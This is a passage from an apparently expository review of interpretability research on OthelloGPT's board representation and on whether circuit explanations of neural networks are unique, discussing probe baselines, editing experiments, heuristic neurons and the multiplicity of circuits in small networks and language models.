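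The finding about late games is less secure. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that when few moves remain, a network may rely on simpler statistical regularities. But when Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions from after move 30, the average number of errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They used a different network and edited every layer, which gives the network less chance to recover the original board from an unedited layer. The network's representation of the board seems to affect its moves even late in the game, although other things may too.

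### How much a probe score proves

Whether an accuracy of 75% is a partial success depends on how much of the board someone could predict without working out any changes of colour. After the moves C5 and C4, for instance, a record of who placed each disc would be wrong about only two of the 64 squares, D4 and D5.

The two earlier comparisons with untrained networks don't settle this question. In the 2022 study, linear probes on an untrained network were right more than 70% of the time, so the trained network's 77% to 80% was only a small improvement. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for an untrained network, but that is worse than always answering "empty", so it is too weak a baseline.

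Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a better comparison. The "floor" is the accuracy that a simple predictor reaches from a restricted description of the input, and the "ceiling" is the best accuracy possible from the full input. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's fullest description for the floor consists of whether each square has been played, by which player and how long ago, with no changes of colour. The normalised score is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

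(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the record of placements, and a score of 1 means it recovers the whole board. Garg tested the original network on 1,000 random games. In this table, the floor and the probe are both linear.

| Measurement | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.762 | 0.803 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.745 | 0.986 |
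| Normalised score | −0.069 | 0.929 |
| Accuracy gained by adding the network's activations to the placement record | −0.001 | 0.180 |

The linear black/white probe does slightly worse than a predictor that doesn't use the network's activations, so its 74.5% is not evidence that the network tracks changes of colour. With the other labels, the probe recovers nearly everything that the placement record misses. The last row supports this reading: adding the activations to the placement record gains nothing with black/white labels and 18 percentage points with the other labels.

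A floor can always be too low, because a better predictor might be more accurate using the same description. When Garg allowed nonlinear predictors, the floors became 0.80 and 0.81 and the linear probes scored −0.30 and 0.92, so the conclusion did not change. Garg's own nonlinear black/white probe scored 0.45, but it had only about 4,700 training positions per square. The 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would score about 0.9 against the same floor. Their evidence from nonlinear probes was therefore sound, even though they misinterpreted the linear probes' failure.

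A high normalised score still doesn't show that a network uses the board. The last layers of the eight-layer network that Hazineh's team trained are an example. The floor also depends on which descriptions it includes. Including rough rules of thumb for changes of colour would raise the floor and lower the scores.

### What other networks confirm

The 2022 and September 2023 papers studied the same trained network and shared an author, so their agreement could have reflected a peculiarity of one training run. The networks trained by Hazineh's team and those in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) make this unlikely. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained eight-layer transformers on ordinary Othello and on variants with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. In every game, linear probes could recover whether each square was mine, yours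 or empty, and adding a probe's direction changed the predicted moves accordingly.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on a mix of ordinary games and games with the symbols for the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two kinds of game looked unrelated at first, but after a single rotation in each layer, their average cosine similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. The arrangement of the board code therefore doesn't depend on which symbol stands for which square.

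Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes because probes can exploit accidental correlations. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and looked for linear maps that align one model's activations with another's. The models matched closely, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence than the earlier work. That seems too generous, because models that receive the same moves could have similar activations without representing the board. The editing experiments are more direct evidence that a network represents the board.

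The 2022 claims that the network encodes the board and uses it to choose moves have therefore survived, but the claim about the format of the encoding was wrong. Li and colleagues could score their probes because they knew the true state of every square, but this didn't show them which description of a square the network used. Even when researchers know a variable perfectly, they can get a misleading negative result if they label it in a way that is natural to people but differs from how the network represents it.

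*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a search for a second linear copy of the board in the network. The researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations in layer 5 and retrained the probe, and its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%. They took this as confirmation that the network has only one linear copy. The 33% is puzzling because a probe with no information could beat it by always choosing the most common state. The figure may be an average that weights the three states equally, or the retraining may have gone badly.

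The linear directions are also related to one another. A standard linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduces a probe that learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each state, and combines them by multiplication. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters, and its parts could reproduce the 192 directions almost exactly. Edits based on this probe reduced errors to nearly zero, even when they changed several squares at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each test position, which makes low error counts easier to achieve, and ordinary linear edits did about as well under the same conditions. The experiments therefore support both descriptions of the format, and the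 newer one also explains why the directions for different squares resemble one another.

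## How does the Othello network get from the board to legal moves?

Much of the work of finding legal moves remains even when the board is fully known. For every empty square, a player has to check lines in eight directions, each of which can trap up to six discs. Probes and edits show that the network encodes the board and uses it, but they don't show how it checks the lines or how it works out the board from the move list.

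The Othello network has only eight layers, so it can't work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time, which would take up to 60 steps. It also can't finish the board for one move and then update it for the next, because each layer can use only what earlier layers computed at earlier moves. If the board for move 20 is complete only in a late layer, the early layers working on move 21 can't use it.

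### Rules about small parts of the board

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the network has no general procedure and instead combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. Their clearest example is neuron 421 in layer 1 (they number the layers 0 to 7), which follows this rule:

If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

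The four squares form a vertical line, and "yours" means belonging to the player who has just moved. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 if B4 does not appear earlier in the move list. The rule is right when the disc on A4 traps those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But it ignores the discs' colours, so it can be wrong. For example, A4 might be legal only because of a line in another direction, and then no disc in column 4 changes colour. Neuron 421 still activates when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and the network needs more layers to reach the right answer. The neuron does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

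Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the lines that make one particular move legal. They found 610 that did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) above 0.99 on 60,000 positions. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 possible lines by that standard and 90.6% by a looser one.

The true coverage may be higher. The 60 playable squares have 960 such lines, and the total reaches 1,036 only if it includes the 76 that start from the four central squares, which are never empty. Excluding these 76 lines would raise the percentages to about 81% and 98%.

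The causal evidence is weaker. Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%. Ablating them in layer 7, the last layer, raised it by 15%, so the neurons there normally lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps even out the probabilities, because a network trained on random legal moves does best by giving each one the same probability.

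They describe the work as an interim report and the bag of heuristics as their best guess. They traced only one rule for colours in detail, and they could not rule out that the network also learned a single concise algorithm. They saw the network's estimate of a square's state rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if many fallible rules were correcting one another. But they used a probe trained on layer 6 to read every layer, so some of this variation may come from the probe.

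### When a list of rules amounts to an algorithm

One reader of the post objected that local checks do not rule out an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over squares and directions, performing a long series of local checks. A transformer would run the same checks in parallel, which could make them look like many unrelated rules. The reader suggested a criterion from the theory of circuits, under which the rules represent an algorithm if a short description can generate them all.

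Computing legal moves from the board comes close to meeting this criterion. One rule generates all 960 lines: an empty square, then one or more opposing discs, then a disc of the player's own. The network still needs separate computations for different parts of the board because it represents each square with its own directions. With 2,048 neurons in each layer, it has plenty of room for them.

The step from moves to board looks less orderly. Neuron 421's rule is a shortcut that does not follow from the rules of Othello, and other parts of the network have to correct it. Another commenter doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better, since it has to work with colours that are only probably right.

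### Describing neurons with decision trees

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which shares two authors with the 2024 post, automated the search. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted activation. The questions could cover whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which move came last, and which discs that move flipped. Each path to a high activation gives a rule such as "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine" (this paper numbers the columns from 0). A neuron's full description is a list of alternative rules.

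In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Each tree could make at most four checks in sequence. That is enough for a line that traps two discs, but a line that traps three takes five checks, so some of the remaining neurons may follow rules that were too long for the trees.

The researchers then replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average values. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

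In a finer test, the researchers checked whether neurons matter for the particular line in their description. For each of the 60 squares, they chose one diagonal line and one line along a row or column, either of which would make a move there legal. They set the neurons for one line to zero and compared positions where only that line was present with positions where only the other was. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of the first group and 9.4% of the second.

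The abstract gives a larger contrast, of about five to ten times. The results match that range only for larger falls in probability, and only when the 12 squares around the centre, where the method worked poorly, are left out. Even without those squares, the probability stayed above a tenth of its original value in about two thirds of the positions where it should have collapsed, so the network must have other ways of recognising these moves. The paper also cites 2025 work by Jim Maar describing circuits that carry colour changes from move to move and do not fit the rule format.

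### Two move orders, one board

A different challenge comes from tests that use only a network's predictions. If a network tracks the board, its predictions should not depend on the order of the moves that led to a position. For example, C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board with White to play, so the same continuations are legal after both.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested compression, meaning whether the network treats two move lists that lead to the same board alike. For each pair of lists, they generated 30 continuations after the first. The network passed only if it also accepted every move of every continuation after the second, where accepting a move meant giving it a probability above 1%. They also tested distinction, using pairs of different boards to check whether the network accepted different continuations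 where it should. Continuations several moves long matter because two boards can allow the same next moves but different moves later.

They applied the tests to two networks that Li and colleagues had trained: the usual one, trained on random games, and another trained on championship games. They also had each network play out games and replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

| Measurement | Random games | Championship games |
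|---|---|---|
| Compression: boards passed | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction: share of the network's distinctions that are real | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction: share of real distinctions the network makes | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Legal games, 10% replaced at random | 0.97 | 0.05 |

This study found that OthelloGPT's board model is robust in the network that nearly all the interpretability work examines. Later papers sometimes cite it as evidence that the board model is fragile, but the failures it found were in the championship network, which also made only legal moves until someone interfered.

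The comparison is somewhat unfair to the championship network. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them may give those moves less than 1% probability and appear to reject them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such tests for depending on sensitive thresholds and proposes a method without one. Replacing moves at random also takes the championship network, but not the other network, far from its training data. Still, the collapse to 5% does not depend on the threshold, and it shows that a network can play legally on familiar games without a reliable model of the board. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2025), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues also took a network trained on real games and tested it on random ones. The network was more likely to produce legal moves when its attention clearly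 encoded which moves depended on which earlier ones.

### Boards with the same legal moves

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what a trained network relies on when it learns something new. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to different move lists that lead to the same board, and its labels for different boards should be unrelated. They repeated the experiment with 100 sets of labels and compared the results with those of a transformer that had never seen Othello. They also trained both networks to answer ordinary questions about the board.

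| Measurement (a perfect score is 1 or 100%) | Trained on Othello first | Not trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.703 | 0.708 |
| Different boards, unrelated labels | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Which colour has more discs | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 96.5% | 85.5% |

By the first two measurements, learning Othello did not help the network to treat each board as a unit. The network also tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. The second score was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks of another design, Mamba, to output the whole board. Even when the output board had errors, its legal moves were often exactly right. They conclude that the networks recover enough of the board to find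 the next legal moves, but not the full board.

The random labels are a harsh test, though. Even if a network encoded all 64 squares perfectly, each in its own direction, two boards that differ in one disc would produce similar activations, and a network trained on only 100 examples would tend to give them the same label. The test boards came from 210 orderings of the same opening moves, so many of them were probably alike. Boards that share their legal moves may also resemble each other more than boards that don't, which could explain part of the merging. By contrast, the last two rows show that learning Othello helped a great deal with questions whose answers depend on the whole board.

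### Discs that do not affect the next move

If training rewards only the next prediction, it is puzzling that the network encodes more than the legal moves require. In a row with an empty square, a white disc, a black disc, and then five more discs, Black can play in the empty square whatever colour the last five are, so a network could ignore those five unless they matter for other lines.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a disc useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They identify three ways in which training can improve the encoding of a disc:

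- directly, because the next prediction depends on it;
- by pre-caching, because predictions later in the game draw on the activations at this move;
- by circuit sharing, because the network uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns where a disc is useful carries over to where it is useless.

To measure these, they trained a six-layer network on about five million random games and fitted linear probes to it. They then repeated the training run exactly, split every weight change into the three parts, and measured how far each part moved the encoding towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals over training, with positive numbers for movement towards that form.

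| Source | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

As expected, useless discs got no clear direct contribution, but the network still learned them, mostly through circuit sharing. Probes read useful discs better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching in a separate run, the network encoded the board much less well.

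This is a plausible explanation of why a network might encode some discs less well than others, but it comes from one training run of a small network, and the measured contributions cover only the 16 central squares. Also, when two lines make the same move legal, changing a disc on either line may leave the move legal, so the definition can count discs on both lines as useless even though the network needs at least one of the lines.

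The gap also can't be large in the original network, where linear probes classify more than 99% of all squares correctly. Even if a tenth of the squares held useless discs and all the probes' errors were on those squares, the probes would still classify at least 90% of those discs correctly.

### What illegal moves reveal

The network's mistakes might show where its rules fail. Cao and colleagues let the original network generate 1,000 games by drawing moves at random according to its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. That works out at about one illegal move in every 500. (Their appendix describes the 7.1% chance of an illegal move by move 58 as accumulated over the game, so it is not the risk on that one move.)

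Researchers sorted illegal moves into three classes: moves on occupied squares, moves on empty squares that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could legally make. They then inserted illegal moves into randomly generated legal games and trained linear probes on the activations in layer 5. The probes told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and separated legal moves and the three illegal classes with 78% accuracy. The activations after a move therefore contain information about whether the move was legal, and often about which rule it broke.

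Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations shifted from each move to the next, because unusually short steps tend to follow an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or 75% with a sparse autoencoder. These are correlations, and they make no causal claim. They also did not match the illegal moves in the network's own games to particular faulty rules, which would have tested the heuristics account directly.

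### A board with gaps, or rules that yield a board

This evidence could mean that the network has a model of the board with some gaps, or that it has a large collection of local rules that together represent the board. For the network trained on random games, the two readings are compatible, because the first describes what the network encodes and the second describes how it computes that encoding.

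The editing experiments show that the network uses the board as an intermediate step between the move list and the legal moves. The compression test supports this, since the network treats different move sequences that lead to the same board almost identically. But neuron 421 and the neurons for single lines are evidence against one general procedure for the whole board. For the championship network, however, the evidence favours rules that work only on familiar games.

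Researchers do not yet know whether a short description could generate the rules that determine the discs' colours. Lin and colleagues planned to collect the rules and rebuild the network from them by hand. If the rebuilt network made the same mistakes as the original, that would be strong evidence that the list of rules was complete, and researchers could then look for a pattern in it.

Othello therefore provides exact ground truth for variables but only partial ground truth for the mechanism. Anyone can compute from the move list what is on each square, which discs a move flipped and which lines make a move legal, and check a method's output against the answer. Some neurons also have a tested description, so researchers can check whether a new method finds the neurons for a given diagonal. But more than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no good description of this kind, so researchers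 have no established answer to compare with an unexpected finding about one of them.

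## What counts as ground truth when several explanations fit?

The disputes so far involve two problems. The first is that networks trained on the same task can work in different ways, as clock and pizza networks do to some degree. Researchers can handle this by establishing the ground truth separately for each network. The second is that several explanations can fit the same network, as happened with the networks that multiply permutations. Studying each network separately doesn't solve this problem, because it is unclear which explanation should count as the ground truth.

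### Thirty networks with perfect scores

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the first problem in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. (They are not the team that developed the theory of modular addition.) They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track parity, which is whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each network read one digit at a time and carried information forward in six hidden units. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

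To find out which hidden units carried the parity, the researchers swapped values between runs. Suppose a network has read 100, which has odd parity. They replace the values of some hidden units with those from a run on 110, which has even parity, and let the network read three more digits, 010. The network should answer "odd" if the replaced units carry the parity and "even" if they don't.

There are only 512 combinations of digits, so every set of units could be tested exactly. A network's circuit size here is the number of units in the smallest set that redirects the answer more than 90% of the time. It was two in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. It could also change during training while accuracy stayed at 100%.

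These results show that some networks spread the parity computation over more units than others, but not that they use different algorithms. A network whose best pair of units succeeds 91% of the time has a circuit size of two. If its best pair succeeded 89% of the time, its circuit size would be at least three, although it might compute parity in almost the same way.

He and colleagues also worked out when a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. The experiment has to rule out every possible network for which the claim is false. Their "information distance" measures how much an average trial helps distinguish the real network from whichever of these is hardest to rule out. If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, the average number of trials needed for a test with a 5% risk of error is at least 3 divided by the distance, so a distance of 0.01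 means at least 300 trials on average.

Different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. One team built a recurrent parity network and a one-way chain of units whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities when they are read, so input-output trials can never tell the two apart. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Showing that a small circuit exists takes much less work than showing that no smaller one does. Researchers can show that three components are enough by finding one set that works, but to show that nothing smaller is enough, they have to rule out every component on its own and every pair. In tests on language models, ruling out all the single attention heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Sets with success rates close to the 90% threshold also need many more trials, because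 halving the gap roughly quadruples the number required.

He and colleagues determined the exact circuit size in six of 16 combinations of language model and task. For recalling the capitals of countries, the circuit had two attention heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in each of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

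Circuit size is a useful label because it can be correct even when several sets of components qualify. Labels that name the components or describe what they compute are harder to justify.

### Counting the explanations of one network

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

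They used the two usual methods of explaining a network. One is to find a circuit that does the task on its own and then work out what its neurons compute. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps, so that swapping their values between runs changes the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. Each method has two steps where more than one answer could fit, and they found multiple answers at all four.

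| Question | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the task? | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two they tried |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 locations, for the two algorithms together |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between an algorithm and a location rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further.

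The totals overstate the disagreement, because any set of neurons and connections that gets the right answers counts as a separate circuit, so adding one harmless connection to a working circuit produces another. Looking at one circuit helps show whether the explanations really conflict.

### Five neurons and 24 interpretations

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer, two in the second and one output neuron. An interpretation consists of a cut-off for each neuron, above which a value counts as 1 and below which it counts as 0, and a logic gate that fits the neuron.

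The published cut-offs imply the following ranges for the four hidden neurons, numbered here from 1 to 4.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | Above 0.693 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 |
| One of each | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | Below 0.151 | Above 0.987 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | Below 0.230 | Above 0.397 | Below 0.777 |

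Each neuron has three levels, so its cut-off can go in two places. If we put the cut-off for neuron 4 at 0.987, the neuron is 1 only when the inputs differ, so it has already computed XOR and the output neuron can copy it. If we put the cut-off for neuron 3 at 0.151, that neuron is 0 only when the inputs differ, and the output neuron can invert it. Both interpretations are on the list, and the output neuron uses only neuron 4 in the first and only neuron 3 in the second.

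Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. Suppose neuron 1 is NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and neuron 2 is NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. With a cut-off of 0.777, neuron 4 could be an OR of these two neurons or a copy of neuron 1. These gates give different results only when neuron 1 is 0 and neuron 2 is 1, which would require both inputs to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

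Much of this ambiguity comes from treating neurons with three levels as if they had only two. Neurons 1 and 2 both fall as the number of 1s in the input rises, and this description doesn't require a cut-off. An intervention could also settle whether the output uses neuron 3 or neuron 4. Researchers could run the network on two 0s and give neuron 4 the value it has when the inputs differ. The output should change to 1 if it copies neuron 4 and stay at 0 if it reverses neuron 3. If the network does something in between, both interpretations are wrong.

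But interventions did not fully remove the ambiguity. All 159 locations in the main example had passed a swapping test, yet they covered two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

### Whether circuits in language models really differ

Four-neuron examples might exaggerate a problem that disappears in larger networks. Three studies from 2026 looked for it in language models and reached different conclusions.

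The most reassuring study is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, lists of unrelated words in which the first five words were later repeated. The models had to predict the word that had followed those five the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were but kept the task the same. They extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output.

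The circuits for common and rare words looked different. In the largest model, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of their combined connections. But connections found only in the circuit for one kind of word helped with the other kinds 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

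Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation had already shown that the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits, but the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted from rarer words got 92% of the predictions right on more common words, but those from more common words got only 72% right on rarer ones.

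In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analyst's choices instead of the inputs. The language model GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including how to remove a component and how to measure the effect. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the computation happens and how many components it involves.

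The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour came from early layers and many components, and the next (28%) was that it came from late layers and few components. Mahale also checked whether the circuits were interchangeable by comparing which sentences each one got right. They agreed hardly more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy.

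That last result is weaker than it looks. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51% of the time, no better than guessing. A circuit that can't do the task is not an adequate rival explanation of how the network does it. The larger circuits were up to 95% accurate, so comparing them depends on whether they made the same few mistakes. In Mahale's stricter analysis, which compares only circuits of equal size and ignores size in the statements, 27% of pairs still had different statements. This is a better estimate of disagreement, although it comes from one model and one task.

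The two studies are compatible. Changing the inputs mostly produced interchangeable circuits when the method stayed the same and the circuits were required to work. Changing the method produced circuits that often weren't interchangeable, partly because many of them didn't work.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined smaller groups of neurons in more detail. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they have when the model reads "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then answered "Simba". Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

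Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. The full group was rarely necessary, and on the Lion King question four neurons were enough in one model. In Qwen3-1.7B, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group worked. The same was true for 7 of 10 such questions in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

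Separate subsets were much more common when the right answer's logit was only slightly above the intermediate answer's. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead of less than 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that dividing line after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense. If a small change in the logits is enough to change the answer, many sets of neurons can produce it. The appearance of several mechanisms may therefore be partly a result of the test, just as a network's circuit size depends on the 90% threshold.

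### What the answer key could contain

People who use these networks as ground truth need to decide what counts as the right answer. There are at least five candidates, and each works only in some cases.

The simplest choice is the best-supported published explanation. It is available now, other researchers have had a chance to challenge it, and they can replace it when a better one appears. But anyone using the 2023 explanation of the permutation networks would have scored a method lower if it found cosets, which turned out to be a real feature of the neurons. The published explanation can also depend on the analyst's settings. In Mahale's study, different settings could have led two competent researchers to publish opposite claims about where GPT-2 small does the same task.

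A more principled choice of ground truth is a class of explanations that predict the same result for every intervention on the network, since there seems to be no substantive difference between them. Sun and Toneva (2026) formalize a version of this idea in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

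Sun and Toneva developed a test that doesn't require knowing the explanations. It takes a variant of one network that uses the same algorithm, and checks whether the variant's internal values are more similar to that network's than to a second network's. If the two networks can't be told apart by their similarity to the variant, the test counts them as equivalent. To try it, they hand-coded six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 variants of each. Four algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with different sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 against each other, but only 0.01 against networks that looked for duplicates.

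The weakness of this approach is that it has to translate an intervention on an algorithm into an intervention on neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm for its task, under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal values, so a flexible enough translation can recognise the input, carry out the algorithm itself and write back whatever values produce the required output. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights, which can't do the name-completion task at all, matched an algorithm for it perfectly.

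Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. However, they found that trained models needed simpler translations than untrained ones, so the complexity of the translation is also evidence, and researchers should report it with the score.

Another option is the most abstract account that all the trained networks share. It would still be correct after retraining with a new random seed, and it might apply to networks that nobody has analysed. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is an attempt at such an account of modular addition. However, it is hard to decide how abstract the account should be. All six of Sun and Toneva's algorithms check whether a list is complete, but that only describes the task. The most abstract possible account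 is what they call a trivial causal model, a single step from input to output, which every network with the right behaviour implements. The most detailed is what they call the trivial interpretation, in which a circuit serves as its own explanation and the account can apply to only one network. An abstract account can therefore serve as ground truth only if researchers choose the level of detail in advance.

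Compact proofs appear to avoid the need to judge whether an explanation is natural or elegant, because the best explanation would be the one that guarantees the highest accuracy with the least computation.

But accuracy and brevity conflict, so the winner depends on how much weight each gets. On accuracy alone, brute force always wins. A proof can also do worse by using more of an explanation. Gross and colleagues measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the independent quantities it must treat as unknown. One of their proofs for the network that finds the largest of four numbers left about 8,000 unknowns and guaranteed 70.2% accuracy. Another used more of what they knew about attention and left about 4,000, but it guaranteed only 67.5% and took roughly twice as much computation, so the proof that explains less of the network wins under the competition's rules.

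The most cautious option is to count as ground truth only the properties that every adequate explanation shares. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this option in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the name-completion task with everything else set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every answer right but shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as chance would give. Yet 20 such circuits had 11 connections in common, and those 11 alone got more than 90% of answers right.

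A shared core can also be too small. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, although those found in most conditions recovered nearly all of it. In the XOR circuit, no neuron has the same gate in all 24 interpretations.

The core also depends on how hard researchers look for alternatives. Without the penalty for overlap, the 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found shared 20 connections instead of 11. They reduced the core further, to three connections that got 86.7% of answers right on their own, and then removed connections from the full model. Removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. So a connection can belong to every known explanation without being necessary. (The second result is puzzling because the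 three connections form a single path, which removing one of them should already break.)

### If all the explanations make the same predictions

One reply is that having several explanations doesn't matter as long as they all predict the same behaviour when something changes. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, in which an explanation has to help people predict and control a system but doesn't have to be the only one. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

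The reply is right about cases like that one. But physicists can prove that the two formulations agree, whereas explanations of a neural network have usually agreed only on the tests people happened to run. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small language model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made no difference. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. A reader could easily conclude that these neurons carry the answer.

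An alternative explanation is that the neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any question of this kind. Both explanations fit all the earlier results, but they predict different outcomes if the neurons are given the values they have on a different question. When Yavuz tried this, almost nothing changed, which favours the constant signal.

Agreement about the output also leaves some practical questions unanswered. Suppose two separate groups of neurons can each change an answer, and two researchers each find a different one. Both will correctly predict what happens when they change their group. But if either claims that their group is necessary, that researcher is wrong, and deleting the group may not remove the behaviour.

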